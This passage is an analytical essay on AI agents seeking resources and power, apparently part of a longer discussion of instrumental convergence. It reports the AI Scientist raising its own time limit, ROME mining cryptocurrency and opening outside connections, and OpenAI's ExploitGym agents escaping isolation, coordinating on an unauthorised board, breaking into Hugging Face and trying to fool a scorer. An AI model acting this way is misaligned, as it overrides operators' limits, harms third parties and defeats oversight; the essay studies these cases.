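In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to invent machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. When some of its experiments hit a time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, its code kept starting new copies of itself until somebody intervened. One experiment saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

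The time limit was in code that the system could edit, so the system was accidentally able to change it. Extending the limit is a small but real example of a system giving itself more computing time because that helped with its task. It didn't take much planning or search, because raising the limit is common advice for a program that runs out of time. The endless copying looks more like a bug, since it didn't help the system do anything.

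ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained for programming tasks, is a more serious case. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that a firewall detected attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

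In one episode, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. It also used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training. The prompts contained no instructions to do these things, and the tasks didn't require them.

*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training by trial and error, but it doesn't explain what mining would have helped the agent do. Money can buy computers, but there is no report that the agent tried to buy any. Another possible explanation is that the agent had learned how to mine from its training text and sometimes tried it, as it tried many other things. It is hard to decide between these explanations because the paper doesn't give the number of episodes or the amount of computing power the agent diverted.

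ROME had a goal in its training environment, broad knowledge of computers, and outputs that reached further than the team had intended. It is therefore not a counterexample to Skalse's argument, which was about solvers. It is evidence against the hope that an agent with limited hardware would never come up with such a plan. But the agent diverted processors it already had access to, and used them for something other than finding better answers. This is nearly the opposite of Minsky's story, in which a machine takes over computers to prove a theorem.

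### The Hugging Face break-in

In the best-documented case, OpenAI was testing AI agents in July 2026 with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well agents can break into software. In each task, the agent has to use one particular weakness to get in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many got around both restrictions.

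OpenAI later invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its own technical report, published the same month, OpenAI said the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

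About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The others ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards during the test.

Many of the agents had a task they couldn't complete. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and in at least some of these, nobody can retrieve the flag through the intended weakness. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

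#### What the agents were after

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting it would have earned them full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, which OpenAI was not running, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

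Like the agent that keeps checking its ten paperclips, these agents already had an answer and kept working to make it more likely to count. Their model of the world was accurate enough for them to break into another company's computers, but it was wrong about the one fact that would have made the attack pointless.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that did stop searching. It had prepared a trick that would also reveal something about the scorer. It estimated that the calculated flag was already more than 90 percent likely to work, that the trick would help in less than 5 percent of cases, and that the risk of the trick ruining its submission was perhaps above 20 percent. It removed the trick and submitted, in effect applying Russell and Wefald's rule with a rough estimate of gain against loss.

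To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
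| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI identified about 60 agents as mainly seeking the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI emphasizes solutions more, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding answers online. In both accounts, the agents wanted a better score. The list has no category for computing power, though some of the 66 agents interested in infrastructure may have wanted it for its computing power.

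These figures are rough. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

#### Whether they took computing power

The agents did take over other people's computers, including machines at Hugging Face and a workspace that someone had rented from the cloud company Modal. But the agents were looking for a better route to the internet when they took over the workspace. The uses OpenAI lists for it all involve access, such as forwarding requests, returning results and publishing data.

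OpenAI had given each agent a budget for reasoning, and some budgets lasted for days. Agents got around these individual limits by using the message board. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organised hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents with little budget left ran risky experiments for the rest. The total amount of computation did not increase, but some agents benefited from far more than their own share. A limit on each agent is therefore less effective than it looks if the agents can communicate.

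The experiments also bear on Omohundro's claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay in operation. Some agents agreed to experiments that would almost certainly end their own chances, including at least one that still had a very large budget. That agent had already seen the calculated flag and expected to be disqualified for it. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote. "Sacrifice rational." This is still instrumental reasoning, because staying in operation is useful only as long as it can raise the score, and this agent thought it no longer could.

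That doesn't explain why it helped the others, since their success would not improve its own score. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and noticed hardly any that took discoveries without sharing any. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool and thinks the habit carried over. So these agents shouldn't be treated as perfect maximisers of their own scores, and their willingness to help was part of what made them dangerous.

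The agents also did damage, apparently by accident. On 4 July, before the attack, agents in an earlier run sent so much traffic through an internal OpenAI service that it stopped working. The search itself caused this harm, regardless of what answers the agents later submitted.

#### How each side can read the incident

People who accept Omohundro's argument can cite the incident as strong evidence. The agents had the narrow goal of passing a test, and to achieve it they obtained passwords, internet access and administrator rights. Many had no definite use for what they obtained. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's machines did so only on the chance of finding something useful there. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many possible goals, and in that sense the agents sought power. The agents also came up with these plans on their own, which is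 stronger evidence against Thorstad's hopes for language models than GPT-4o's refusal to infect people with tumours is for them.

The incident fits Skalse's distinction equally well. These systems had a great deal of information about computers, their score depended on what happened on other machines, and their outputs reached those machines. OpenAI had isolated the agents to keep their outputs from reaching other machines, but the isolation failed. Karnofsky could argue that a program that only printed suggestions would have done no harm. Tallinn could reply that this is why he wanted designers to explain what guaranteed that there would be no side effects.

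The argument from limited hardware does worst. The agents examined a minute fraction of their possible actions, and breaking into Hugging Face was still among them. OpenAI did find that agents with more computation for reasoning were more likely to take part in the message board, so a tighter limit would probably have reduced the danger. (It might have worked simply by giving each agent less time to come across the board.)

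The danger also came partly from what training had rewarded, as one would expect from the objections to counting goals. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had increasingly probed off-limits parts of its environment, and that this sometimes earned a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time that way and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

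The tendency to break into systems outside the task also depended on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it fell to less than a hundredth of its previous level when OpenAI ran its models with the instructions and software that customers normally get. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any strong optimiser will seize whatever it can. But the harm may not fall in proportion, because hundreds of agents joined the attack only after a few had found a way in and told the others.

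Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. Some agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to, though it kept using stolen credentials. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

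Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also gone beyond their instructions. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar improvised message boards in incidents involving these agents.
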